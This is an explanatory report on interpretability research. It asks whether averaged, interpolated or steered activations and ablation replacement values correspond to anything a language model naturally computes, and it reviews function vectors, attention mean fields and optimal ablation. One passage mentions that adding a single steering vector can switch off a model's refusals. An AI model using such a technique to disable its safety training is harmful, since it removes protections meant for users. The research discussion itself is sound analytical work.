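# Do Averaged or Interpolated Activations Correspond to Anything a Model Computes?

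## What activations are and four senses in which one can be natural

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network turns an input into an output by studying its activations, the numbers it computes in between. Much of the field's evidence comes from experiments in which researchers overwrite some activations during a run and observe how the output changes. Often no input produced the new values, which may be an average over hundreds of inputs, a point halfway between two activations, or an activation pushed some distance in a chosen direction. Such values may not correspond to anything the network computes in ordinary use, and researchers who call them "natural" or "unnatural" can mean several different things.

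### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Almost all language models today are transformers, networks made of a stack of similar layers (GPT-3, a large model from 2020, has 96). The model first looks up a vector, an ordered list of numbers, for each token in the prompt. Each layer in turn then revises these vectors.

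*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) set out the vocabulary that much of the field now uses for this process. Each token position has one running vector, called the residual stream. Every layer reads the stream by multiplying it by a matrix of learned weights, computes something from the result, and adds its output back to the stream. The vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Whatever a layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them subtracts it.

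A layer contains two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions: in "Ann arrived on Monday and left the next day", a head could copy information about "Monday" into the stream at "day". The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes every resulting number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. The simplest such function, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, the stream h passes through a layer in two steps:

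h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

This description leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales the vector before each component uses it. The stream at any depth equals the token's starting vector plus everything the heads and MLPs have added so far.

In this report, an activation is the vector at one layer and one token position during one run. It is natural if it comes from an ordinary run on real text, with nothing overwritten.

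### Interventions

Suppose a model answers "Wednesday" to the prompt "What day is two days after Monday?" A researcher runs it again, halts it at a middle layer, and overwrites the activation at the last token with the matching activation from a run on "What day is two days after Wednesday?" The remaining layers then finish the run. If the answer changes to "Friday", the overwritten vector carried the answer, or at least something from which the later layers compute it. This is activation patching, the most common kind of intervention. Barez and colleagues measure its effect as a difference,

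effect = M(normal run) − M(altered run),

where M is a score such as the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one.

In ablation, researchers try to find out what a component contributes by removing its information. They replace its output with zero, an average, or its output on another input. The model has computed the output on the other input, but it may never have computed zero or the average.

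### How researchers build states that no input produced

The average of the activations from a set of inputs is the set's centroid:

c = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n

The researcher chooses the set. It might contain every prompt that mentions Monday. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) group prompts by their answer, so "two days after Monday" and "three days after Sunday" go into the same average.

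Interpolation takes two activations (or two centroids), a and b, and moves along the straight line between them:

m(t) = (1 − t)·a + t·b

At t = 0 this is a, at t = 1 it is b, and at t = 0.5 it is the midpoint, which is the average of a and b.

Steering adds a fixed vector v to whatever activation is there, multiplied by a strength λ:

h̃ = h + λv, usually with v = c₊ − c₋

Here c₊ and c₋ are the centroids of two contrasting sets, such as prompts that a model refuses and prompts that it answers. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) defines the method this way and applies the vector at every token position.

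All three constructions produce a weighted sum of natural activations in which the weights add up to 1. In an average, or a point between two others, no weight is negative, so the result stays inside the convex hull of the originals, the shape a tight elastic skin would form around them. Steering can leave the hull because it gives a negative weight to the activations used to compute c₋. Starting from c₋ itself, a strength of 1 reaches c₊, and a strength of 3 goes past c₊ by twice the distance between them. Large interventions do occur in practice. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) cites patching experiments that multiply a feature's value by as much as 15.

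### Why an average leaves a curved or clustered set

Natural activations are thought to occupy a region much smaller than the hull, so a point inside the hull may still be unnatural. Researchers call this region, which is often curved or clustered, the activation manifold. In mathematics a manifold is a smooth shape such as a line or the surface of a ball, but interpretability researchers use the word more loosely. Wurgaft and colleagues fit smooth curves and surfaces to activations. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) models the space as a mixture of many local clouds, each stretched along a few directions.

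A circle of radius 1 shows the difficulty. The midpoint of the points at 0 and 90 degrees, (1, 0) and (0, 1), is (0.5, 0.5). Its length is √0.5, or about 0.71, so it lies inside the circle. In general, the midpoint of two points separated by an angle θ has length cos(θ/2), which equals 1 only when the two points coincide. The straight line between any two different points on the circle lies inside it except at the two ends. If seven points are evenly spaced around the circle, one for each day of the week, their average is the centre, which is a distance of 1 from each of them.

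Statisticians who work with directions and other curved data have long faced this problem. They usually compute the ordinary average and then move it to the nearest point of the surface, as *A Lower Bound for Estimating Fréchet Means* (2024) describes. On a sphere, that means rescaling the average to length 1, which turns (0.5, 0.5) into the point at 45 degrees. This fails when the average is the centre, because every point of the sphere is then equally near. *Differential Geometry for Model Independent Analysis of Images and Other Non-Euclidean Data* (2018) therefore defines the mean only when the nearest point is unique. The seven weekdays on a circle have no mean in this sense, although the centroid formula still returns a vector for them.

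Even without curvature, an average can land where few or no activations lie. If activations form two tight clusters, the midpoint between the clusters falls in the gap. A single round cloud has a similar problem in high enough dimensions, because nearly all of its points lie at about the same distance from the center and almost none lie near it.

### What averaging keeps and what it loses

Suppose we have 100 activations, each of length 10. Each is the sum of a shared part of length 6 and an individual part of length 8, and the shared part and the 100 individual parts are all perpendicular to one another (6² + 8² = 10²). Exact right angles are an idealization, but in a space of 4,096 dimensions, the size of the activations in one of the Llama models, two directions chosen at random are almost always close to perpendicular.

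Averaging leaves the shared part unchanged, with length 6, but shrinks the individual parts. The sum of 100 perpendicular vectors of length 8 has length 8 × √100 = 80, and dividing by 100 reduces that to 0.8. The length of the average is therefore √(6² + 0.8²), or about 6.05. The individual parts' share of the squared length falls from 64% in each original activation to less than 2% in the average. Averaging more examples would reduce their combined length further, in proportion to 1/√n for n examples.

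All 100 originals are far from this average, about 8 units away, but they are even farther from one another, about 11.3 units apart. A centroid can therefore score as typical on a test that only measures distance.

How much the loss matters depends on what the later layers use. If the 100 prompts all have Monday as their answer, the shared part contains whatever represents Monday and everything else the prompts have in common, such as the language, the format of the question, and perhaps the position of the token. The individual part contains the rest, such as the starting day and the number of days added. A later layer could work from the average if it uses only the answer, but not if it uses the starting day. The shared part also includes whatever is common to all text. Subtracting one centroid from another removes what both sets have in common, which is a good reason to steer with the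 difference.

Layer normalisation stretches the shortened average back to length 10 before a component uses it. This raises its shared part to 9.9, compared with 6 in every natural activation in the example. Later components therefore receive an exaggerated version of what the inputs had in common, with most of the detail missing.

### Four senses of "natural"

Researchers mean different things when they say that an intervention pushes a model "off-manifold". For Mishra and colleagues, the manifold is the set of states that prompts can produce. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) train a second network on a billion activations to learn how they are distributed, and being on the manifold is closer to being statistically ordinary. A state can be natural in one of these senses but not the other, and there are two further senses that neither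 covers.

An activation is *reachable* if some input produces exactly that vector. A model has a finite vocabulary and a limit on input length, so the number of possible prompts is finite. With 100,000 possible tokens in each of 1,000 positions, that number has 5,001 digits. The vectors these prompts produce are isolated points, and Mishra and colleagues call everything between them holes. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that in a standard transformer two different prompts almost surely produce different vectors at the last token. "Almost surely" means that the weights for which two prompts collide have zero volume among all possible weights. The proof treats activations as exact real numbers, and coarse rounding can create collisions.

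Reachability is a very strict standard. If you add a billionth to one entry of a natural activation, then in exact arithmetic almost certainly no prompt produces the result. The altered vector still meets the other three standards, because it lies where natural activations lie, later layers process it as they did the original, and it represents whatever the original represented.

An activation is *in-distribution* if it lies where activations from ordinary text are common. This is a matter of degree, and it depends on what counts as ordinary text. A prompt that repeats one rare token a thousand times produces activations that are reachable by definition but may be far from any that normal prose produces. It also depends on which activations are used for comparison. Grant and colleagues call an altered activation divergent if it falls outside the natural activations of the class it is supposed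 to represent. By that standard, a typical activation for Tuesday is divergent if the experimenter meant to create one for Monday.

An activation is *naturally processed* if later layers handle it the way they handle natural activations. This can be true even of vectors far outside the natural distribution. Grant and colleagues give the example of adding to an activation h a change δ in the null space of a weight matrix W, so that Wδ = 0 and W(h + δ) = Wh. If a component's output depends only on the first entry of a vector, for instance, adding 1,000 to the second entry doesn't change that output, though it may affect a later component that depends on the second entry. Networks can also have stable regions, where small changes to an activation barely affect the output.

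Transformers are nonlinear, so the output for an average of two activations is generally not the average of their outputs, as it would be in a purely linear network. Suppose that two natural activations give a certain ReLU the inputs 4 and −4. Its outputs are 4 and 0, which average to 2. At the midpoint of the two activations, its input is 0, so its output is 0 rather than 2.

The weekday circle shows a clearer failure. Suppose a later layer scores each day by how well the activation lines up with that day's direction. At Monday's point, Monday scores 1, its two neighbours score 0.62, and the other four days score below zero. At the centre, all seven days score zero, which doesn't happen at any point on the circle.

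A patch can fail even when the vector it writes in is both reachable and common. Suppose we patch the activation at "Monday" from one prompt into the position of "Friday" in another. The positions after it have already picked up information about Friday in earlier layers, and attention heads in later layers read from those positions as well. A prompt can produce each vector separately, but none produces the combination, and the later layers may respond to it in a way they never respond to real text.

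An activation is *meaningful* if it stands for a value of a concept that the model uses. Barez and colleagues define a concept broadly, as a reusable unit of information that can be identified across contexts, whether or not people have a word for it. If a model stores a person's age as a position along a straight line and later layers compute with that position, the midpoint between the activations for ages 7 and 9 stands for 8, even if no prompt produces that exact vector. A natural activation can also be meaningless with respect to the concept under study. If that concept is the day of the week, the vector at a comma in a recipe is reachable, common and normally processed, but it need not stand for any day.

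The centre of the weekday circle is harder to interpret. It could mean "some day, unknown which", but only if the model uses such a value, and the geometry doesn't determine whether it does.

### Why it matters which sense applies

Researchers define some of their central terms through interventions. Barez and colleagues, for example, call a circuit (the part of a network that carries out some behaviour) necessary if ablating it damages the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything outside the circuit receives activations from a different, corrupted run. Both tests depend on how the model responds to altered states. Grant and colleagues observe that such experiments assume these states are realistic for the model, and that researchers often leave this assumption untested. If it is false, a drop in performance may reflect what *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*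 (2026) calls "generic model disruption", and provide little evidence about the representation the researcher meant to manipulate.

Different claims require activations to be natural in different senses. The claim that a certain head computes the answer in ordinary use requires states that later layers process naturally, but it can still hold if no prompt produces those states. The claim that a centroid *is* the model's representation of Monday requires the centroid to be meaningful, which takes much more than being close to the data. Whether a state is in-distribution is often the easiest of the four senses to measure, so it is tempting to use it as a proxy for the others.

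Reachability matters most when the claim is about what users can do. Mishra and colleagues note that AI safety researchers often take steering experiments as evidence that a model's safety training is brittle, because adding a single vector can switch off its refusals. Someone with the model's weights can add that vector, but a user who can only type needs a prompt that produces the same state, or another state with the same effect.

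## What the average of many activations represents

We can average any set of activations, whether the model processed the prompts in the same way or in many different ways. The average, or centroid, therefore doesn't show on its own whether the prompts share a computation. A more informative test is to compare the network's output from the centroid with its average output from the individual activations.

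### The output of an average and the average output

A unit that computes ReLU(x − 0.5) outputs 0 when its input is 0 and 0.5 when its input is 1. Its average output over those two runs is 0.25. In a third run on the average input, 0.5, it would output 0, so the average activation summarizes the two runs that took place and does not predict the third.

Mathematicians call this difference the Jensen gap. It is zero for a linear function. For a smooth function f of one variable, with inputs x whose average is c,

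average of f(x) − f(c) ≈ ½ · f″(c) · Var(x)

The gap is large only if the function bends near the average and the inputs are spread out. The ReLU in the example bends only at 0.5. If the inputs are 1 and 2 instead, both lie above the bend, so the average output and the output of the average are both 1. A centroid can thus behave much like the activations it averages if they are tightly clustered, but may behave like none of them if they are scattered.

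Attention also makes the average output differ from the output computed from averages. An attention head's output is a sum of values (vectors it reads from other positions), each multiplied by an attention weight, and the average of a product is generally not the product of the averages. Suppose that in half of all contexts a head gives some word a weight of 0.9 and reads the value 1 there, and in the other half it gives the word a weight of 0.1 and reads −1. The word's average contribution is (0.9 − 0.1)/2 = 0.4, but the average weight is 0.5 and the average value is 0, so their product is 0. The difference of 0.4 is the covariance between weight and value, which is positive here because the head gives the word more weight when its value is higher.

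### Predicting centroids from average attention

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) tests how well average attention predicts centroids in real models, to see how much these gaps matter. The paper groups activations by token type, meaning the token's entry in the vocabulary, so each layer has one centroid for "October", averaged over every occurrence in a body of text.

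They first run a model over roughly two million tokens of web text and record, for each head, how much attention a token of type s gives on average to tokens of type t. These averages form a table P, which they call a kernel, and each of its rows sums to 1. The kernel covers the 1,000 most common types, which make up about two thirds of the text. Two extra columns hold the attention that goes to the first position and to all rarer types. The predicted output of a head for type s is then

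ẑ(s) = Σₜ P(s, t) · v(c(t))

where c(t) is the centroid of type t and v is the head's map from an activation to a value. This formula ignores the covariance between weights and values, and it applies v to the centroid instead of averaging v over the occurrences.

The prediction starts from the embeddings, the vectors that the model looks up before its first layer. At each layer, the researchers add the predicted outputs of all heads to the current centroid and apply the model's own MLP once to the result. Leaving out layer normalisation,

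m(s) = c(s) + Σ ẑ(s), summed over heads

next c(s) = m(s) + MLP(m(s))

The new centroids become the input to the next layer. Once the kernel exists, this procedure runs no text through the model and fits no parameters. It still depends on the model's ordinary behaviour, because the kernel comes from attention the model computed on real text.

The main score is the cosine similarity between predicted and measured centroids, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The researchers first subtract the mean of all the centroids, because the centroids share a large component that would raise the score of any prediction. They also tried seven simpler substitutes for the measured kernel. The scores below are averages over layers.

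| Where the attention weights come from | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2 2B | Qwen-3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured kernel | 0.907 | 0.830 | 0.816 |
| No context: each type goes through the model alone | 0.797 | 0.686 | 0.521 |
| How often words occur near each other in the text | 0.834 | 0.724 | 0.258 |
| One average row, the same for every query type | 0.786 | 0.682 | 0.430 |
| Equal weight on every type | 0.776 | 0.666 | 0.061 |
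| Rows shuffled among types | 0.672 | 0.616 | 0.245 |
| First layer's kernel at every layer | 0.561 | 0.712 | 0.591 |
| Kernel averaged over layers | 0.732 | 0.702 | 0.114 |

The measured kernel scores highest in every comparison, so it matters which type attends to which, and at which layer. Some of the very low Qwen scores exaggerate its lead, because a few dimensions of that model have extreme values and errors in them can distort a whole prediction. With those dimensions held fixed, the score for the co-occurrence substitute rises from 0.258 to 0.498 and the score for the layer average rises from 0.114 to 0.622, compared with 0.826 for the measured kernel.

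A cosine of 0.9 can also leave a large error in position. In GPT-2, the predicted centroid misses the real one by 43% of the typical distance between a centroid and the common centre. The error is 59% for Gemma-2 and 64% for Qwen-3. The method recovers the direction of most centroids well, but their position only roughly.

Most of the error comes from applying the MLP once, to the average. Starting from true centroids, that step lowers the cosine by about 0.02 to 0.03 per layer, while the two approximations in the attention formula each lower it by at most about 0.005. Adler and colleagues also compared the MLP's output at the centroid with its average output over all occurrences. In GPT-2, the cosine between the two is 0.995 at the first layer but only 0.65 in the middle of the network. The error in the predicted centroid is smaller because the MLP's output is only one part of the residual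 stream.

In Llama-3.2-3B, the same gap makes the prediction much worse. The average cosine over all layers is 0.499, compared with 0.719 for Llama-3.1-8B. The attention formula works as well as in the other models, but the MLP in the second layer multiplies the incoming error by 17. About 25 of that MLP's 8,192 internal units cause nearly all of the excess error, because the incoming error is large enough to push them across the bend in their nonlinear function. A small error in the average can therefore change the output much more in one network than in another.

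Predicting a centroid well is also much easier than predicting the individual activations averaged to form it. After rescaling so that every dimension counts equally, token type explains about 90% of the variance in activations at GPT-2's input, but only about 25% by layer 11. Late in the network, the centroid for "October" is still well defined and fairly predictable, but most of the variation between activations comes from the context.

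### Replacing attention with its average

Adler and colleagues tested whether average attention is all a model needs by substituting it for the actual attention in three sizes of Pythia (160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters), a model family with published checkpoints from throughout training. They used a finer average than the one behind the centroid predictions. At each position, they divided the attention among the preceding token types according to the average weights, then combined the average value of each type. The result depends on which tokens are present but not on their order. They made the replacement in every head at every layer for tokens of the 1,000 most common types, and left the other third of positions unchanged.

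Up to about training step 100, the replacement changes the loss by only a few thousandths of a nat. (The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, and each extra nat divides the probability of the correct token by about 2.7.) The model is learning quickly at this stage, and its own loss has already dropped by more than three nats, but its attention heads are barely selective. Each token type receives attention roughly in proportion to how often it occurs, regardless of its value, so the covariance between attention and value, which an average omits, is close to zero.

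The added loss from averaging starts to rise around training step 128 and climbs steeply between steps 1,000 and 2,000, when induction heads form. These heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it, which is a simple form of in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from the prompt. Where an induction head attends depends on the text, and averaging over many texts removes that dependence. The rise comes at the same point in all three models, although the largest has 75 times as many parameters as the smallest. Results from a more limited set of checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, which has a different architecture and training data, are consistent with the same explanation. By about 100 billion training tokens, the added loss is between 2.5 and 2.8 nats in OLMo-2 and the two larger Pythia models, so the correct token becomes at least 12 times less likely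 on (geometric) average.

Average attention still predicts the centroids of GPT-2, Gemma-2 and Qwen-3 when they are fully trained, which is compatible with the Pythia result. Much of a head's response to a particular context cancels out over many contexts and hardly affects the centroid, but predicting the next token in any one context depends on it. In a trained model, a token's centroid therefore describes a component that its occurrences share and leaves out much of what the model uses to predict the next token.

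The 2.5 nats may not all reflect missing information, because replacing every head at once also puts the network into states that don't normally occur, and these could do damage of their own. One control measures the loss on random tokens, where context can't help predict the next token, so losing information from the context shouldn't raise the loss. In GPT-2, the replacement lowers the loss by 0.82 nats on random tokens but raises it by 2.36 on natural text and 9.90 on prompts that teach a task by example. In Gemma-2, it raises the loss by 2.00 nats on random tokens and 2.36 on natural text, so general disruption may explain much of the increase on natural text. Disruption can't easily explain Gemma-2's 18-nat increase on prompts that teach a task.

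### Function vectors and task vectors

Such prompts also provide the best-known evidence that an average can be useful. Given "hot: cold, fast: slow, good:", a language model will usually continue with "bad", although the prompt never mentions antonyms. Two groups showed in 2023 that a vector can capture the task and transfer it to a prompt without examples.

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) first tested a plain centroid, the average of the last-token activations from many antonym prompts at layer 12 of GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model. When they added this average during runs on single words, the model gave the correct antonym 24.3% of the time. Over six tasks, adding the plain centroid at layer 9 raised accuracy only from 5.5% to 9.5%.

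A more selective average worked far better. To find the heads that matter, Todd and colleagues ran the model on prompts with shuffled answers, replaced one head's output with its average from correct prompts, and measured how much more probable the right answer became. They kept the ten heads with the largest effect and added up their average outputs:

v(task) = Σ ā(head, task), summed over the selected heads

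Adding this function vector brought GPT-J to 57.5% with no examples in the prompt. In Llama 2 70B, a function vector built from 100 heads raised accuracy from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only questions that the model answers correctly when given ten examples. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences, such as "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", where GPT-J's accuracy rose from 0.3% to 67.7%. Function vectors lose most of their effect when researchers add them in late layers, which suggests that they start a computation in later layers and don't simply contain the answer.

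*In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) takes its task vector from a single run, though the vector is often presented alongside the function vector as if both were averages over prompts. The researchers gave a model a few examples of a task followed by a dummy question, and saved the activation at the last token in a middle layer. They then wrote it into a run that contained only a new question. This kept about 80–90% of the accuracy that the examples give, compared with 10–20% for runs with neither examples nor vector. When the prompt showed one task and the vector came from another, the model mostly did the vector's task. For example, when the prompt showed verbs being changed to the past tense and the vector was for the "-ing" form, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time.

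A task vector is reachable by definition, since a prompt produced it, whereas a function vector almost certainly isn't, because it combines averages over many prompts. But Hendel and colleagues found that 50 task vectors for the same task, made from different examples and dummy questions, form a cluster distinct from those of other tasks. So single runs contain something that specifies the task and varies little from prompt to prompt, and an average could plausibly isolate it.

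### What a single run computes

The success of a function vector shows that later layers respond to it usefully, but not that any run produces it. In the simplest case, every antonym prompt produces the same task component plus other content that varies between prompts. Averaging keeps the shared component and shrinks the rest, so the function vector is a less noisy version of something each run computes.

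The experiment could succeed equally well if half of the prompts produced the vector (2, 0) and the other half produced (0, 2). Suppose one later component carries out the task by reading the first number, and another does so by reading the second. If each component needs an input of at least 1, the average, (1, 1), activates both, and the model answers correctly. A researcher who sees only this success might conclude that the model represents the task as (1, 1), although none of the prompts produced that vector.

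In real models, more than one vector can trigger the same task. Adler and colleagues built two function vectors for Gemma-2 2B, each by summing the average outputs of ten heads. They chose the heads for the first vector by the 2023 method, and those for the second by how far a head's output on task prompts differs from its average on general text. For antonyms, the two sets share only two heads, yet the vectors give accuracies of 57% and 79%. At most one of them can be the vector the model itself uses, and we can't tell from the accuracies which one, if either. Subtracting the heads' average output on general text from the first vector raised its accuracy from 57% to 82%, so some of what the heads output on text in general had been lowering accuracy.

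A vector can also carry only part of a task. In GPT-2 small, the same researchers' vector for naming capitals made the model name a capital city in all 120 tests, but almost never the right one.

Ablations provide some of the evidence from ordinary runs needed to narrow the possibilities. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) replaced the outputs of heads of this kind with averages and found that the heads drive in-context learning. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in all three models tested, removing them hurts performance on prompts with examples more than removing induction heads does. These results show that the heads matter, but not that their outputs in a given run resemble their average.

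What function vectors represent depends heavily on how the prompt presents the task. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, computed function vectors separately for each prompt and found that vectors for the same concept are nearly perpendicular when one comes from an open-ended prompt and the other from a multiple-choice prompt. The average of two perpendicular vectors of equal length lies 45 degrees from both, so pooling the formats would produce a direction that neither format uses. An average taken within one format also contains information about that format. When the researchers added antonym vectors to a Llama model that was processing the word "salty", the vector from English prompts made "sweet" more likely, the one from French prompts favoured the beginnings of French words, and the one from multiple-choice prompts mostly favoured an opening bracket.

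Opiełka and colleagues found heads whose outputs for the same concept are more alike across formats. But in all four models they tested, none of the top five such heads was among the top five by causal effect. Vectors from these heads steered the models more consistently across formats than vectors from the heads with the largest causal effects, but usually less strongly when the formats matched. So in these models, the vector that best triggers a task is different from the vector that best represents the concept.

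In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closest to showing what one run computes. They tested whether the function vector from a single prompt is a sum of contributions from that prompt's own examples. To isolate an example's contribution, they restricted the last token's attention to that example and the question. A weighted sum of these contributions matched the full vector with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 in Gemma-2 2B, and it recovered most of the full vector's effect when they added it to a prompt without examples. This agrees with a conjecture in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples and acts like one representative example.

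So a run computes something like a weighted average over the examples in its own prompt, with weights that depend on those examples. Wang and colleagues tested prompts in which most examples were ambiguous. For instance, "put, put" would be ambiguous because it fits both forming the past tense and copying the word. In one set of prompts, three of the ten examples were unambiguous. Those three received 61% of the relevant heads' attention to the examples in normal runs, but 32% when the researchers prevented the examples from exchanging information. A function vector averaged over many prompts preserves the result of this weighting where the prompts agree, but we can't tell from it how any one run arrived at its weights.

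## Replacing a component's output with an average

The result of an ablation depends on the value that replaces the component's output, and researchers have not agreed on what that value should be. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, write the importance of a component (an attention head, an MLP or a single neuron) for a task as

Δ = average over inputs x of L(M(x, r), M(x))

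where M(x) is the model's normal prediction, M(x, r) is its prediction when r replaces the component's output, and L measures how far apart the two predictions are.

### The replacement values in use

In the table, a(x) is the component's output on input x, and X′ is another input drawn at random from the same task.

| Method | Replacement | What it removes | What it leaves | What it may insert |
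|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Everything, including what is the same for all inputs | Nothing | Whatever later layers read from a zero |
| Gaussian noise | a(x) + ε, with ε ~ N(0, σ²) | Some of the detail | The rest of the detail | Random changes |
| Mean | average of a(X′) | All differences between inputs | What the inputs have in common | A value the component may never output |
| Counterfactual mean | average of a(π(X′)) | All differences between inputs | What the altered inputs have in common | A value the component may never output |
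| Resample | a(X′) | Everything specific to x | What the inputs have in common | Details of the other input |
| Counterfactual | a(π(x)) | The altered detail | Most other facts about x | The detail put in its place |
| Optimal constant | a*, the constant with the lowest Δ | All differences between inputs | Whatever constant content helps | As little as a constant allows |

The function π alters an input to remove the information the task needs. In the most studied task, indirect object identification (IOI), the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John", and π replaces the names with random others. A counterfactual ablation therefore removes the identity of the names but keeps the grammar. It works best when the original and altered prompts match token by token, which is easy to arrange for IOI but hard for broader behaviours.

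*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) points out that zero ablation in a transformer is the same as deleting the component, because each component adds its output to the residual stream. Mean ablation is equivalent to replacing the component with a fixed vector. Training adjusted the later layers to work with the component in place, so deleting it is not neutral.

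Adding noise removes an uncertain amount of information. One method for locating stored facts adds noise to the embeddings of the tokens that name a subject, such as "Eiffel Tower". The noise has three times the normal spread of token embeddings. When Li and Janson did this in GPT-2 XL, the average probability of the right answer fell from 30.6% to 12.3%. Replacing the subject tokens with a single fitted constant instead lowered it to 8.7%, so the noise had probably left some usable information.

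### Three methods, three rankings

Suppose a model has three components, A, B and C, each with two equally likely outputs. Later layers use the outputs of A and B as they are, but use only the size of C's output, not its sign. The score is the average squared change in the number that the later layers use.

| Component | Outputs | Zero | Mean | Resample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 or 11 | 101 | 1 | 2 |
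| B | 3 or −3 | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| C | 4 or −4 (only size matters) | 16 | 16 | 0 |

Component A ranks first under zero ablation, C under mean ablation, and B under resample ablation. Each component ranks first under one method, second under another, and last under the third.

For A and B, the score under mean ablation is the variance of the component's output. Under zero ablation it is the variance plus the square of the mean, and under resample ablation it is twice the variance, because the replacement varies as much as the original. Nearly all of A's score under zero ablation comes from the constant 10 that A adds on every input. Whether that should count depends on the question, since the model needs the 10 but A does little to distinguish one input from another.

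C's two outputs both have size 4, but their mean is 0, so mean ablation gives later layers a value they never normally receive from C. This makes C look like the most important component, although nothing downstream depends on which of the two outputs it gives.

### The case for and against the mean

The main argument for mean ablation is that it isolates the part of a component's output that varies. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, argue that mean and resample ablation keep a model closer to its usual activations than zero or noise ablation does, and that they preserve whatever is constant across the prompts. A researcher can then study how a model picks the right name without also disrupting its ability to produce English. Mean ablation can also give more stable results than zero ablation. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026),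 a study of how models adapt to languages with little training data, scores for selected attention heads varied more under zero ablation.

Component C shows the main argument against replacing an output with its mean. The mean is a good replacement if the later computation is close to linear. Li and Janson note that if the computation is exactly linear and error is measured as squared distance, no other constant does better. If the computation is not close to linear, the mean can be arbitrarily bad, because a nonlinear function of the average input can differ from the average of its outputs.

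The mean also depends on which prompts are averaged. IOI prompts differ in length, so if each position is averaged separately, the mean at the last position of the longest prompt includes only that prompt. This mean therefore keeps the information that the ablation should remove. Li and Janson avoid this by pooling the later positions.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson ask how well the model could have done on the task without a given component. They require replacing the component's output with a value that carries no information about the current input, which they call total ablation. Zero, mean and resample ablation meet this requirement, but noise and counterfactual ablation don't, because their replacements still depend on the input.

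A total ablation can do harm in two ways. *Deletion* is the loss of information the component normally supplies. *Spoofing* is the harm done by the replacement value. That value may make the model treat x as some other input, or it may contradict other components' information about x, so later layers receive a combination that never occurred in training.

Consider a model with two possible inputs, each with its own correct answer, and one component that tells them apart. Without the component's information, the best the model can do is give each answer a probability of one half, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69 nats. If we instead insert the component's output from the other input, the model gives the wrong answer with certainty and the loss is infinite. The model has lost the same information in both cases, but the second loss is higher because of spoofing, where the inserted output passes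 false information to the rest of the model.

All total ablations delete everything the component conveys about x, so the one with the lowest loss contains the least spoofing. Optimal ablation therefore uses

a* = the constant a that minimizes the average of L(M(x, a), M(x))

A random replacement, as in resample ablation, can't have a lower average loss than the best constant, because its average loss is an average over the losses of the constants it draws from. The amount by which another total ablation method's loss exceeds the optimal loss measures the extra spoofing that the method causes.

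In the three-component example, the best constants are 10 for A, 0 for B, and either 4 or −4 for C, which give scores of 1, 9 and 0. C's score of 16 under mean ablation therefore came entirely from spoofing.

No formula gives the best constant, a*, for real models, so Li and Janson started from the mean and improved it by gradient descent, using a separate constant for each token position. They compared the methods on the indirect object identification (IOI) task in GPT-2 small, ablating its 156 attention heads and MLPs one at a time.

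| | Zero | Mean | Resample | Counterfactual mean | Optimal | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss Δ | 0.0584 | 0.0405 | 0.0559 | 0.0412 | 0.0035 | 0.0296 |
| Optimal loss as a share of this loss (median component) | 11.1% | 33.0% | 17.7% | 31.7% | 100% | 88.9% |
| Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | 0.590 | 0.825 | 0.828 | 0.833 | 0.907 | 1 |

By definition, the optimal constant has a lower loss than zero, mean or resample ablation, so only the size of the gap is informative. For the median component, using the optimal constant avoids about two thirds of the loss under mean ablation and almost nine tenths of the loss under zero ablation. The rank correlations are more independent evidence that the optimal constant measures something useful, if counterfactual ablation is a good standard. Li and Janson consider counterfactual ablation the best of the earlier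 methods where suitable prompts exist.

Optimal ablation doesn't remove all spoofing, because a component that always conveys something definite may have no neutral value. On the weekday circle, for instance, every point represents a day, and the centre may mean nothing. The method also doesn't require the constant, a*, to resemble anything the component outputs, so a* may be neither reachable nor in-distribution.

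A fitted constant could also make the model perform the task by a route it doesn't normally use. Li and Janson acknowledge this risk but think it unlikely for complex tasks, because spare mechanisms would waste the network's capacity. However, GPT-2 small has well-documented backup heads for IOI, the task on which they tested the method. The risk is greater when researchers fit constants for all the components outside a circuit at once.

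*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, later implemented optimal ablation for finding circuits, but fitted the constants to predict the text of the task rather than the original model's output. A constant can therefore score well by making the model better at the task than it was, whereas under Li and Janson's version no constant can score better than the unmodified model.

### The same problem with input features

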